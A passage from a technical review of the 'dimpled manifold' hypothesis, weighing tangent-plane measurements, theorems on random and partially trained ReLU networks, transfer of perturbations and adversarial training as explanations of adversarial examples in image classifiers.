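| Calculated from chance ratio | 101% | 102% | 101% |

The measured R predicts the attack lengths well. The largest gap is for the on-manifold attack on CIFAR-10, which has to cover a distance of 1.87, possibly far enough for the curvature of the boundary to matter. The predictions for the effect on the scores are rougher, and for ImageNet the reported effect is closer to the chance value. Shamir and colleagues' formula, as written, measures this effect from the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original image, which may explain some of the difference. On the whole, these results are the same finding in other units, so they do not independently support it.

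The length of an on-manifold attack sounds impressive until one compares it with an attack confined to a plane that has nothing to do with images. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues made this comparison possible in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023). They confined PGD to random subspaces, for instance by allowing it to change only a random selection of colour values, and repeated this for many budgets and subspace sizes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For Euclidean budgets, the success rate depended almost entirely on a single quantity,

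ε · √(dimension of the subspace / n).

An attacker thus needs √(n/k) times the budget to succeed as often in a random k-dimensional subspace as in the whole input space. For the values of k that Shamir and colleagues used, this multiple is 7 on MNIST, 4.9 on CIFAR-10 and 6.5 on ImageNet. Their on-manifold attacks needed a smaller multiple on MNIST and ImageNet, so the estimated tangent planes there were easier to attack in than random planes of the same dimension. The tangent planes were harder to attack in than random ones only on CIFAR-10.

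Godfrey and colleagues derive the same rule for a linear score. Restricting the attack to a random subspace scales the length of the available gradient by √(k/n), the chance ratio. They also found that success rates dropped much only when the attacker could use less than about a tenth of the dimensions. All three tangent planes have far fewer dimensions than that.

### Errors in the tangent planes

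An R close to chance could also come from a bad estimate of the tangent plane. If the estimated plane were unrelated to the true one, even a perfectly perpendicular perturbation would give roughly the chance ratio.

There is good reason to doubt the estimates, because each plane touches the learned surface at the autoencoder's reconstruction of the image rather than at the image itself. Shamir and colleagues report that the distance between the image and its reconstruction is 2.1 on MNIST (about 2 times the length of the perturbations), 7.88 on CIFAR-10 (about 26 times) and 38.76 on ImageNet (about 260 times).

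If we calculate the distances from the reported mean squared errors instead, they shrink to about 0.15 for MNIST and 3.9 for ImageNet. That would make the MNIST plane fairly trustworthy, but the CIFAR-10 plane would still touch the manifold about twice as far from the image as the decision boundary is, and the ImageNet plane about 26 times as far.

On either reading, an unaltered photograph is further from the learned surface than the attack moves the photograph. The surface is so coarse that it can't show whether the attack has left the manifold. At best, it provides a direction to compare with the perturbation.

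That direction can also be wrong if the surface bends between the image and its reconstruction, so a small error in position can make a strong effect look much weaker. On the wavy surface used earlier, z = 0.5 + 0.05 · cos(πx), a vertical perturbation of the cat at x = 0 has an infinite R. If we use the tangent at x = 0.1 instead, R falls to about 21, and at x = 0.5 it falls to 6.4.

This gives defenders of the dimpled manifold hypothesis a reasonable reply to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results. The reply works less well for MNIST. A poor estimate of the tangent plane should push R towards 7, but the measured value was 3.68, so the estimated plane must contain directions to which the network is unusually sensitive. MNIST also had the smallest reconstruction error relative to the perturbation, which makes its tangent planes the most trustworthy, and its result contradicts the claim most clearly.

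### Artificial surfaces

The best evidence for the claim comes from artificial data, where Shamir and colleagues knew the surface exactly. In the 2021 version, they trained fully connected networks on points from curved surfaces and measured the direction of a single PGD step. The average R was 32.77 in one experiment and 18.11 in another, compared with 4.90 by chance. The on-manifold part made up about 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the step's squared length, compared with 4.2 per cent by chance. The score changed about seven times as steeply in a typical off-manifold direction as in a typical on-manifold direction in the first experiment, and about four times as steeply in the second.

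These effects are large, and there is no doubt about k or the tangent planes. Yet Shamir and colleagues left the experiments out of the 2022 revision and replaced them with pictures of networks trained on points from a line in a plane and from a flat sheet in three dimensions. Each network had one hidden layer of 4,000 neurons. After 200 passes through the data, the gradients at the points are almost perpendicular to the line or sheet. With so few dimensions, random directions would make angles of around 45 degrees with the line and 35 degrees with the sheet, so these gradients are also more perpendicular than chance predicts, although the revision gives no average ratio.

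Fully connected networks can therefore develop unusually steep off-manifold gradients, but this doesn't show that image classifiers do. The steep gradients that Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi found come from parts of the initial weights that training leaves unchanged, and these should matter less in a convolutional network. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has only 27 weights, and small patches of photographs vary at least slightly in all 27 directions, so training can adjust every part of the filter.

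Either that difference or errors in the tangent planes might explain why the effect is so large for the artificial data and so small for photographs. Separating the two explanations would require testing a convolutional network on images with a known manifold.

### Perturbations among the principal components

Principal components don't require an autoencoder, but they describe the whole collection of images rather than the surface near any one image. The doctoral thesis *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* used them to examine the directions of the shortest perturbations for twelve networks. It compared a good, a middling and a poor network on each of four tasks with small colour images, two of which were based on CIFAR-10. For 10,000 images per network, the thesis used a version of DeepFool to find a nearby point on the decision boundary, then measured how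 much of the path from the image to that point lay along each principal component.

The components fall into three groups:

| Principal components | Share of the images' variance | Share of the perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 70% | Less than about 1% |
| Middle | 29% | The largest share per component |
| Lowest | 1% | 40 to 80% together |

These shares add up the sizes of the components, not their squares, so they are not directly comparable with 1/R². A random direction gives each component the same share on average, so thirty of the 3,072 components would get about 1 per cent by chance. A share below 1 per cent for the top group therefore need not mean that perturbations avoid it. The large total for the lowest group mainly reflects how many components it contains.

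The departure from chance is in the middle components. Li and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10 gradients fit this. In their network, components 301 to 800 accounted for 23 per cent of the gradient's squared length, compared with 16 per cent expected by chance. Both results suggest that networks are most sensitive to changes in directions where images vary a little, rather than where they hardly vary.

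This pattern fits the view that perturbations change real but fragile features. It fits the dimpled manifold hypothesis only if the manifold is curved, because data on a flat manifold would not vary at all in the direction perpendicular to it. The thesis suggests that the dimples might lie in the middle components, but notes that its findings do not directly show the manifold's shape.

The thesis also measured the distance to the boundary when the search could use only the three to eight components with the most variance, which is roughly equivalent to an on-manifold attack. The resulting changes were easy to see. Parts of CIFAR-10 photographs turned black, and faint sleeves appeared on some Fashion-MNIST clothing. Across eight sets of networks, the rank correlation between these distances and test accuracy averaged 0.66, compared with 0.19 for unconstrained distances.

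A network's accuracy is therefore some evidence of how far the boundary is along the manifold, but little evidence of how far it is in the direction an attacker would choose. This agrees with Stutz, Hein and Schiele's view that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors. The dimpling and tilting accounts both predict this difference between the two directions.

*GeoDetect* (2026) found a similar pattern in CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as points in a shared space. In this space, the directions that clean images use least account for a larger share of squared length in adversarial images than in clean ones. This is useful for detecting attacks, but the comparison doesn't include random changes. Adding random noise to a point in this space would also increase its share in those directions, so the result shows that attacks move images away from the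 usual region, but not that they do so more than chance predicts.

### Tasks with a known manifold

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built a task in which they could follow the manifold exactly. A program draws a random curve as a 60 × 60 pixel image, and the network decides whether the curve crosses itself. The image depends only on the coordinates of 100 points along the curve, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions in a space of 3,600. The program can also recompute the correct answer after any change to the curve.

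They trained a ResNet-34, a convolutional network, on 66 million such images, and it classified 98.75 per cent of the test images correctly. They then attacked it in two ways:

- A PGD attack that could change the pixels freely, by up to 0.15 in Euclidean length, reduced accuracy to 12.86 per cent.
- A PGD attack that could change only the numbers from which the program draws the curve reduced accuracy to 94.8 per cent at the most damaging of nine budgets.

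Confining the attack to the manifold therefore removed more than 90 per cent of the errors. The remaining errors tended to involve curves close to the true boundary between the classes, such as loops that barely touch, which people also find hard to classify.

The difference between the two attacks is weak evidence about perpendicularity on its own, because a random change to the pixels would also leave the manifold. Nor can we calculate R from the two budgets, since the second is in units of the program's inputs rather than pixels. However, the number of dimensions cannot explain everything here. Under Godfrey and colleagues' rule, an attack in a random subspace should become more successful as its budget grows, but accuracy under the on-manifold attack was lowest at a budget of 0.075 and recovered at larger budgets, up to 64 times as big. Large changes often altered the correct answer,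 and the network's answer usually changed with it.

With enough data, a network can classify almost every point on the manifold correctly and still misclassify points just off it. Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of the images, which adds off-manifold dimensions but no new kinds of curve. Accuracy under the on-manifold attack rose to 98.62 per cent, but the network became more vulnerable to changes in the pixels. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had already found the same dependence on the number of off-manifold dimensions using circles.

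Kindermans and Staats also split some perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, for a network trained on noisy images, and found that most of the effect came from the off-manifold part. At most 200 of the 3,600 dimensions were on-manifold, so a random direction would have at least 94 per cent of its squared length off the manifold. This finding therefore also needs to be compared with a chance ratio.

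*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) takes the dimpled manifold hypothesis as a central question. Bell projected the MNIST digits onto a flat subspace spanned by 28 principal components, which gave him a manifold he could measure with certainty, and calculated the same norm ratio for the networks' gradients. The ratio expected by chance is √(784/28), or about 5.3, but Bell uses histograms to compare the networks with one another and gives no average to compare with this value.

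He also tested whether off-manifold gradients cause the vulnerability. He added the norm ratio to the training loss to penalize gradients that left the subspace. The resulting networks had more of their gradient along the manifold but were only slightly more robust, and adversarial training helped much more. If steep off-manifold gradients were the main cause, removing them should have helped a lot. But the penalty may have removed only some of them, and an attacker needs just one steep direction.

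In another experiment, Bell measured the angle at which straight paths cross the decision boundary. For each path, he found a crossing point, located 5,000 more boundary points very close to it, and used them to estimate the boundary's orientation. Paths from an image to an adversarial example crossed at closer to a right angle than paths between two test images. A boundary that runs alongside the manifold would produce this pattern, but so would almost any boundary in a high-dimensional space, because a path that was not chosen to cross the boundary at a right angle will usually run nearly parallel to it.

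### A measurement that would settle the question

To settle the question, researchers need images whose manifold they know exactly, and tangent planes that touch it at those images. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) provides two such collections. One starts from dSprites, a set of 64 × 64 pixel pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts that vary in size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position, so its manifold has four dimensions. The other uses photographs of 20 objects from COIL-20, which vary in viewing angle, image rotation and size, so its manifold has three. Both manifolds lie in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

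Koulakis and Seibold sampled each kind of variation in small, regular steps. To find a tangent direction at an image, they subtracted the previous image from the next one and divided by the distance between the two steps. This method of finding the tangent plane requires neither an autoencoder nor a guess at k. They used the collections to study how well generative models fit a manifold, not to study adversarial examples, but they intend the method for classifiers as well.

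A straightforward adversarial experiment on these images would be to train convolutional networks to name the objects, find the shortest adversarial perturbation for each image and calculate R. The chance ratio is 32 for dSprites and 37 for COIL-20. Because both correspond to angles above 88 degrees, the experiment should report the on-manifold share of the squared length instead of the angle. Chance predicts a share of about 0.1 per cent. A share ten times smaller than that across many images and networks would support the perpendicularity claim, since the experiment could have contradicted it.

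An untrained network of the same design would be a better baseline than a random direction. The gradients of a convolutional network are not random even before training, because its filters and pooling steps favour some patterns over others. If an untrained network already had the same R as the trained one, training could not be the cause.

The experiment should also separate the off-manifold directions at each image into those along which other images vary and those along which none do. If the perturbation lies mostly in the first group, that would suggest fragile features on a curved surface. Steep gradients in the second group would suggest that training either makes use of the network's freedom away from the data or never corrects it.

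Simple shapes and rotating objects differ greatly from ordinary photographs. Shapes on a pixel grid also change in small jumps, which makes the surface less smooth. Koulakis and Seibold's next steps include handling this effect better and adding richer kinds of variation. A more realistic alternative would be to train and test a classifier only on images from a generator with a known number of inputs. Every image would then lie exactly on the generator's surface, and the tangent plane would touch the surface at that image.

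## Does training bring the boundary to the manifold?

Measurements on a trained network show where its decision boundary lies, but not how it got there. In the metal-sheet argument, the boundary starts some way from the data manifold, and misclassified images pull it toward the manifold during the first passes through the training data, called the clinging phase. If the boundary is already as close before training as it is afterward, the clinging phase explains little about its final position.

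### The evidence for clinging

Shamir and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence. The first is the pair of small simulations in the 2022 revision, one with data on a line in a plane and the other with data on a flat sheet in three dimensions. Over 200 epochs, or passes through the data, the boundary first aligns with the line or sheet and then bends around the points. The simulations show that the boundary can cling to the manifold, but each has only one off-manifold direction, compared with about 3,000 for a CIFAR-10 image.

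The second is a curve of the average distance between images and the boundary during training on CIFAR-10. In the 2021 version, Shamir and colleagues merged the ten classes into two, the even-numbered ones (planes, birds, deer, frogs and ships) and the odd-numbered ones (cars, cats, dogs, horses and trucks). At the end of each epoch they took 100 random images, including any that the network misclassified, and followed the adversarial direction from each until the label flipped. This method slightly overestimates the distance. The average distance fell during the first epochs and then stayed roughly constant. The 2022 revision repeats the measurement with a ResNet-50 and all ten classes.

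The fall is what clinging predicts, but the curve is weak evidence for three reasons:

- The first measurement in the 2021 version comes at the end of an epoch, after hundreds of updates, so it does not show how close the boundary was before training.
- The distance is approximately the score divided by the length of the gradient. It falls whenever the gradient grows faster than the score, whether or not the boundary is settling along the manifold. A boundary that tilts towards the data, or a network that learns fragile features, would produce the same fall.
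- Shamir and colleagues expect shallow dimples to have little effect on the average distance, so they predict a flat curve for the dimpling phase. A network that had simply stopped changing would also give a flat curve.

Shamir and colleagues also compare their two phases with two that Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported in 2017. They describe the 2017 phases as a network gaining information first about its inputs and later about the desired outputs. But Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that the layers gain information about the labels in a short first phase, then discard information about the input in a long second phase. Andrew Saxe and colleagues found in 2018 that the second phase depends on the type of neuron. It appeared with neurons whose output levels off for large positive and negative inputs, but generally not with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative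 inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Most image classifiers use ReLUs or close relatives. The comparison therefore adds little support, especially since neither of the 2017 phases concerns the distance to a boundary.

### Closeness before training

A series of theorems shows that untrained networks already have boundaries close to any given input. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) considered ReLU networks with random weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For almost every choice of weights, following the gradient from an input x changes the sign of the score within a distance of about ‖x‖/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof shows that the score of a random network is rarely much larger than ‖x‖/√n and that the gradient stays above a fixed length throughout the neighbourhood of x, so a short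 path is enough to change the score's sign.

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) removed the condition on narrowing layers for networks with one hidden layer and showed that one gradient step is enough. The paper scales the input to length √n. The score and the length of the gradient are then both around 1, and the gradient changes by only about 1/√n for each unit of distance. The score is therefore nearly linear over a few units, so a step of around 1 crosses the boundary. For n = 3,072, that step is about 2 per cent of the input's length.

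*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to deeper ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, again because these networks are close to linear over short distances. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) extended it to other types of neuron. Daniely's 2025 theorem covers random convolutional networks, though its bound is loose for photographs.

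In a random two-layer ReLU network, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.71 · ‖x‖/√n, and the gradient has a length of about 0.71. The typical distance to the boundary is therefore the same as for a random linear score, or about 0.34 for a CIFAR-10 image with a root mean square colour value of 0.5. Shamir and colleagues measured an average distance of about 0.3 after training, so training need not move the boundary far to produce that result.

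Shamir and colleagues concede in the 2022 revision that the boundary starts close to the images when the dimension is high. This leaves a weaker version of clinging, in which training brings an already nearby boundary even closer. It also leaves open why training doesn't push the boundary away. Theorems about random networks cannot explain this, because they do not involve training.

Daniely and Schacham also trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, scaling the images so that ‖x‖ = √n. For most of the 1,000 digits they tested, they found an adversarial example a few units away. The distances after training were therefore of the same order of magnitude as those the theorem gives for random weights.

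### Weights that training never reaches

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi explain why closeness can survive training. Melamed is also one of the three authors of the dimpled manifold paper. They assume that all the data lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace that passes through the origin. The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, and its score is

f(x) = u₁ · σ(w₁ · x) + … + uₘ · σ(wₘ · x),

where σ is the ReLU function and wᵢ is the list of n weights through which neuron i receives the image. The starting weights are random, with variance 1/n. The output weights uᵢ are +1/√m or −1/√m at random and stay fixed, so training changes only the first layer.

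Each update to wᵢ is a multiple of a training image, so training never changes the off-manifold part of wᵢ from its random starting value.

Natural data cannot reveal these leftover weights, because their product with any image in the subspace is zero. An attacker who leaves the subspace can use them. The off-manifold part of the gradient is the sum of the leftover weights of the active neurons, meaning those with a positive input, each multiplied by its uᵢ. Theorem 4.1 gives a lower bound for its length. If a fraction p of the neurons is active at an image, then

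‖off-manifold part of the gradient‖ ≥ √( p · (n − k) / (2n) )

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−(n−k)/16).

For n = 3,072, k = 128 and p = 1/2, the bound is about 0.49, and the chance of an exception is negligible. The typical length is about 0.69, because a step in the proof makes the bound loose by a factor of √2. A companion result, Theorem 6.1, gives an upper bound of 0.98.

In this setting, the steep off-manifold gradient is left over from the start of training, contrary to the dimpled manifold account, in which the network develops it to make learning easier. The loss provides no training signal about this gradient, because changing the leftover weights does not affect the loss.

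In this setting, training tends to move the boundary away from the data in the off-manifold directions, which counts against clinging. Before training, the score of the CIFAR-10 image above is typically around 0.24, and the boundary is about 0.34 away. If training raises the score to 3 while the off-manifold gradient stays near 0.69, the distance along that gradient grows to about 4.3. This is short compared with the image's length of 28, but over ten times the 0.3 measured for a real network. Leftover weights in a network this simple would therefore not make photographs as easy to attack as they are. In deeper networks, however, training the later layers could magnify the leftover gradient.

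Second, training should make perturbations less perpendicular to the manifold. The gradient of an untrained network has no preferred direction, so its norm ratio R equals the chance ratio. Training then does not change the off-manifold part of the gradient but usually lengthens the on-manifold part, because the score has to rise from one class to the other along the data. R should therefore fall below the chance ratio, as it did when Shamir and colleagues measured it for MNIST and ImageNet.

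### From a steep gradient to an adversarial example

A long gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example, because neurons can switch on or off along the way. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi therefore prove separately, in Theorem 5.1, that a perturbation exists. It points along the sum of all the leftover weights, with the signs of the uᵢ, and moves against the current label. If q is the fraction of neurons that are active and have an output weight of the opposite sign to the label, its length is at most

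8√2 · |f(x)| · (1/q) · √( n / (n − k) ).

The direction is the same for every image and only the required length varies, so this is a universal perturbation.

The theorem applies only to very narrow networks. It requires

n − k ≥ 32 · (m − 1) · log(m² · n).

With n = 3,072 and k = 128, the left side is 2,944. The right side is about 2,730 for 8 neurons and about 3,180 for 9, so the hidden layer can have at most 8 neurons. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi call this condition a technical limitation of their proof. The length bound is also loose. If q is 1/4, the bound is about 46 times the score, so for a score of 1 it exceeds the length of the CIFAR-10 image.

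The gradient gives a much smaller linear estimate of the perturbation's length, about 1.4 times the score. For the universal direction, the estimate should rise to about twice the score, because with half the neurons active that direction makes an angle of about 45 degrees with the off-manifold gradient at any one image. Theorem 5.1 therefore proves that such perturbations exist but is not a useful guide to their size.

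### Smaller starting weights and regularisation

If sensitivity is left over from the starting weights, making those weights smaller should reduce it. The upper bound in Theorem 6.1 is proportional to the standard deviation of the starting weights, so reducing their variance from 1/n to 1/(2n²) lowers the bound for CIFAR-10 from 0.98 to about 0.012.

L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared length of the weights, should also help. The leftover weights get no gradient except from this penalty, which pulls them towards zero. With step size η and penalty strength λ, each update multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, so after T updates they are (1 − ηλ)^T times their initial size. In the tilting account, regularisation works by preventing overfitting, but here it helps even if the network has not overfitted.

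Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi tested both remedies on small datasets, training every layer this time. They stopped training each network once it classified every point correctly by a set margin. The smaller starting weights were a third of the usual size.

| Data | Network | Boundary after a standard start | Boundary with smaller starting weights or an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points on a line in a plane | 2 layers, 100 neurons | Close to the line | Much further away |
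| 25 points on a sheet in three dimensions | 2 layers, 400 neurons | Close to the sheet | Almost perpendicular to the sheet |
| 7 points on a line in a plane | 5 layers, 100 neurons in each | Close to the line | Almost perpendicular to the line |

The perpendicular boundaries are the vertical walls that Shamir and colleagues say training would not produce. Training does produce them when the starting weights are small, so the dimples in the small simulations probably depend on the starting weights. The result does not fully refute the idea that dimples make training easier, because Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi used step sizes two to ten times larger for most of the networks with small starting weights and do not report how many updates each network needed.

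They also tested a three-layer network on two datasets with many off-manifold directions. One consisted of random points on a sphere in a 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space, and the other of MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components. Dividing the first layer's starting weights by larger factors made off-manifold and unrestricted attacks longer. It had almost no effect on attacks within the data's subspace, as expected if only the leftover weights had changed.

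### A flat dataset without off-manifold gradients

One experiment in the 2021 version of the dimpled manifold paper seems to contradict Theorem 4.1. Shamir and colleagues placed artificial images in a flat 128-dimensional subspace of a 3,072-dimensional space and separated the two classes with a straight boundary. After training, R was 1.0001, so the on-manifold part of the attack step was about 70 times as long as the off-manifold part. They took this as a sign that nothing pushes a network to leave a flat manifold. But for the same n and k, the theorem gives an off-manifold gradient of at least 0.49.

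The two results are compatible, because R is a proportion and the theorem concerns a length. If the off-manifold part is 0.49, the on-manifold part must be about 35. Training on this data would favour a gradient that steep. The label depended on whether the average of 128 random numbers was above or below 0.5, and such averages cluster tightly around 0.5. By a rough calculation, the images were about 1.1 from the true dividing line on average, and some were almost on it. Training can keep lowering the loss on those images by making the score steeper along the data.

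The training details in the appendix may also explain some of the difference. Shamir and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and an L2 penalty of 10⁻⁶. Under ordinary gradient descent, this penalty would shrink the leftover weights by one part in a billion per update, far too little to matter. But they used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update to each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. This rescaling can magnify the effect of a tiny penalty and can also move the weights out of the data's subspace, so the theorem does not cover training with Adam. They used PyTorch, and if they kept its default starting weights, the variance of those weights was only a third of what the theorem assumes.

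The results on the curved artificial surfaces are harder to explain by leftover weights. Shamir and colleagues used the same training settings for these surfaces, but R was far above chance. The surfaces are so strongly curved that images on them vary in almost every direction of the input space, so training adjusts all the weights. An untrained network would have had an R near chance, which means training must have turned the gradient away from the tangent plane. This is the best evidence that networks can develop off-manifold sensitivity during training.

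### Transfer between networks

Leftover weights can explain why one perturbation works on many images, but not why it works on many networks. If two networks start from different random weights, their leftover gradients point in unrelated directions. In 2,944 off-manifold dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√2,944, or 0.018. A perturbation along the first network's leftover gradient would therefore change the second network's score only about 1/54 as much as an equally long perturbation along the second network's own leftover gradient, and would be as likely to strengthen the correct answer as to weaken it.

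Bubeck and colleagues note that real universal perturbations work across both images and networks. For random ReLU networks, they prove only that a single direction works across images. That direction is a sum of one network's random weights, so another network would have a different one.

In Nakkiran's experiment, most perturbations from ordinary PGD also fooled a freshly trained network. His budget of 2.5 was about eight times the average distance to the boundary that Shamir and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, whereas unrelated directions would require 54 times that distance, so most of those perturbations must have used something that both networks had learned. Leftover weights would better explain his other attack, whose perturbations hardly ever fooled a fresh network.

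This can be tested by varying the starting weights. Adversarial examples caused by leftover weights would transfer well between networks that share their starting weights, even if those networks train on different images from the same subspace, and hardly at all between networks that start from different weights. Any transfer that remains when the starting weights differ must have another cause.

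### Longer training, curved data and deeper networks

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that leftover weights stop mattering if training continues for long enough. Under the usual loss, once every example is on the correct side of the boundary, the trained parts of the weights keep growing while the leftover parts stay the same size, so the relative contribution of the leftover parts shrinks toward zero. Haldar and colleagues accept that real training is finite, so starting weights still matter in practice. The shrinking is also very slow, because an example with a score of 10 changes the weights only about 1/150 as much as one with a score of 5.

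They propose a cause that does not disappear. In their model, the data form several clusters, each on its own flat k-dimensional patch. The patches are parallel, but a random shift moves each of them off the others' plane. The shifts give the network a gradient in off-manifold directions, so training can reach those weights. Haldar and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network trained to the limit classifies new points from the clusters correctly with high probability, yet has both on-manifold and off-manifold adversarial examples. For C clusters with the classes evenly balanced, the length of the off-manifold perturbation is at most a constant times

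k / √( C · (n − k) · τ² ),

where τ is the standard deviation of the shift in each coordinate.

The bound would shrink towards zero as the gap between n and k grows if τ² stayed fixed, but the theorem's assumptions require τ² to fall roughly in proportion to 1/n, so the Euclidean length levels off. Only the largest change to a single colour value keeps shrinking. The bound for on-manifold perturbations is comparable or slightly smaller, so the theorem does not imply that the shortest perturbation is perpendicular to the manifold.

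Their off-manifold perturbation follows the sum of the clusters' shifts, added for one class and subtracted for the other. Position along this direction predicts the label, so it is a useful feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, and a small perturbation can reverse that feature. The direction depends on the data rather than the starting weights, so two networks trained on the same clusters would share it, and this kind of off-manifold perturbation could transfer between them.

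Haldar and colleagues' simulations fit this difference. Making the starting weights a hundred times smaller improved robustness only slightly on data with shifted clusters, and so did an L2 penalty. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi saw a large improvement on data without shifts. The benefit of small starting weights therefore depends on whether the data vary off the manifold.

Haldar and colleagues also added grey borders to MNIST digits. The border was the same in every image, so it could not contain a useful feature. Convolutional networks still became easier to fool as the border grew, until the Euclidean distance needed to fool them levelled off. This result favours leftover sensitivity over learned features as the explanation. They also trained ResNet-18 networks to tell dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. The estimated dimension of the data hardly changed, and accuracy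 was about 99 per cent at each resolution, but the networks became more vulnerable to changes of a fixed size per colour value as the resolution rose.

Photographs probably fall between the two models. According to Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 216 principal components account for 95 per cent of the variation in CIFAR-10. The images still vary slightly along the other components, so training changes those weights too, but slowly. Li and colleagues' figures for a trained DenseNet fit a mixture of learned and leftover sensitivity. Components 301 to 800 had a larger share of the gradient than expected by chance, which suggests learning. Components 801 to 3,072 had about 73 per cent, close to the 74 per cent expected by chance, as leftover random weights might produce. But an untrained convolutional network's gradient may not be spread evenly across components, so confirming this interpretation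 requires measuring the same network before training.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi leave open under what conditions on a curved manifold, the data and the network a small perturbation perpendicular to the tangent plane exists. Their proof does not extend to curved manifolds because a direction that points off the manifold at one image can lie along it at another, and training on the second image then changes the weights that matter at the first. Their five-layer experiment suggests that depth is less of an obstacle than curvature, but it used only seven points on a line.

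### Separating clinging from closeness at the start

To test for clinging, researchers would have to measure the distance from the images to the boundary before the first update and then every few updates during the first epoch. They would also need control points, such as the same images after a large fixed shift off the manifold. If the boundary clings to the manifold, it should move closer to the images than to the shifted copies, whereas it should approach both if the score only becomes steeper everywhere.

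A second experiment would vary the starting distance and the starting steepness separately. Adding a constant to an untrained network's score moves the boundary away from the images without changing the gradient, and rescaling the off-manifold part of the first-layer weights changes the steepness. On data with a known manifold, such as the image collections of Koulakis and Seibold, researchers could then train each version to the same average score and compare the final distances:

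| Final distance to the boundary depends on | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Neither starting distance nor starting steepness | Training brings the boundary in and sets the depth of the dimples |
| Starting steepness only | Training moves the boundary, but the depth of the dimples is left over from the start |
| Starting distance | Training does not reliably pull the boundary to the manifold |

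## Does adversarial training deepen the dimples?

In the 2022 revision, Shamir and colleagues predict that a network trained on adversarial examples with correct labels will have much the same decision boundary as a conventional one, but with deeper dimples. Suppose each dimple has depth ε and the attack moves each cat down by 2ε, to a point ε below the boundary. A new network that learns to label the moved cats "cat" must pass its boundary below them, so its dimples have to be about 2ε deeper. The moved images are still very close to the data manifold, so the clinging phase should hardly change. Three consequences follow:

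- The boundary turns more sharply between neighbouring clusters.
- The distance to the boundary grows in off-manifold directions but stays about the same along the manifold.
- The gradient gets a larger on-manifold part, so perturbations begin to resemble the target class.

As direct evidence, Shamir and colleagues show two small networks that start from the same weights and train on data from a flat sheet in three dimensions. The adversarially trained network has visibly deeper dimples. Ilyas and colleagues instead argue that adversarial training changes what the network learns by stopping it from relying on non-robust features.

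### Deeper dimples in the cosine example

In the earlier example, the boundary is z = 0.5 − a · cos(πx), and neighbouring cats and guacamoles are 1 apart on the line z = 0.5. The squared distance from the cat at x = 0 to the boundary point at horizontal position x is

D(x) = x² + a² · cos²(πx).

For small x, cos²(πx) is about 1 − π²x², so

D(x) ≈ a² + (1 − π²a²) · x².

The bracket turns negative when a exceeds 1/π (about 0.32 of the spacing between examples), so the nearest boundary point shifts sideways. At a = 0.5, the two nearest points are 0.42 away, in directions 54 degrees from the vertical. Moving straight down still reaches the boundary, but takes a step of 0.5. This fits Shamir and colleagues' expectation that the old off-manifold direction will need only a slightly larger step.

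The gradient at x is (−πa · sin(πx), 1). At the cat, it is (0, 1) whatever the depth, because the cat is directly above the bottom of its dimple. For an image slightly to one side, at x = 0.1, the on-manifold share of the gradient's squared length rises from 0.2 per cent at a = 0.05 to 49 per cent at a = 1. The gradient prediction therefore holds for images that are not exactly at a dimple's centre.

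The curvature at the bottom of the dimple is the second derivative of the boundary's height, which is aπ². If the spacing between dimples stays fixed, making a dimple three times as deep makes its bottom three times as curved, so deepening the dimples cannot make the sheet flatter there.

### Gradients of robust networks

Robust networks have gradients closer to the data manifold. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, attacked networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, then used a generative model to reconstruct each adversarial example as a natural-looking image. They used the distance between the example and its reconstruction to estimate how far the example was from the manifold. This distance was smaller for adversarially trained networks on all three datasets, and it shrank further when training used stronger attacks.

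The clearest figures come from Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*. They generated digits on a known 10-dimensional surface in a 1,024-dimensional space, so their tangent planes touched the surface at the images themselves, unlike those of Shamir and colleagues. The part of the gradient that lay along the surface made up 0.31 of the gradient's length in a conventional network (about 10 per cent of its squared length) and 0.68 in an adversarially trained one (about 46 per cent), compared with 0.1 by chance (about 1 per cent).

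These results also count against the claim that conventional gradients are unusually perpendicular to the manifold. The conventional gradient's on-manifold part was larger than chance predicts on all six of Bordt and colleagues' datasets. For the CIFAR-10 images in their user study, it averaged 0.27 of the gradient's length, compared with about 0.22 by chance. Shamir and colleagues' ratio for CIFAR-10 corresponds to 0.18, compared with 0.20 by chance. Among other differences between the two measurements, Bordt and colleagues trained their classifier on an autoencoder's reconstructions rather than the original photographs, and they used the gradient of one class's score rather than that of the difference between two classes' scores.

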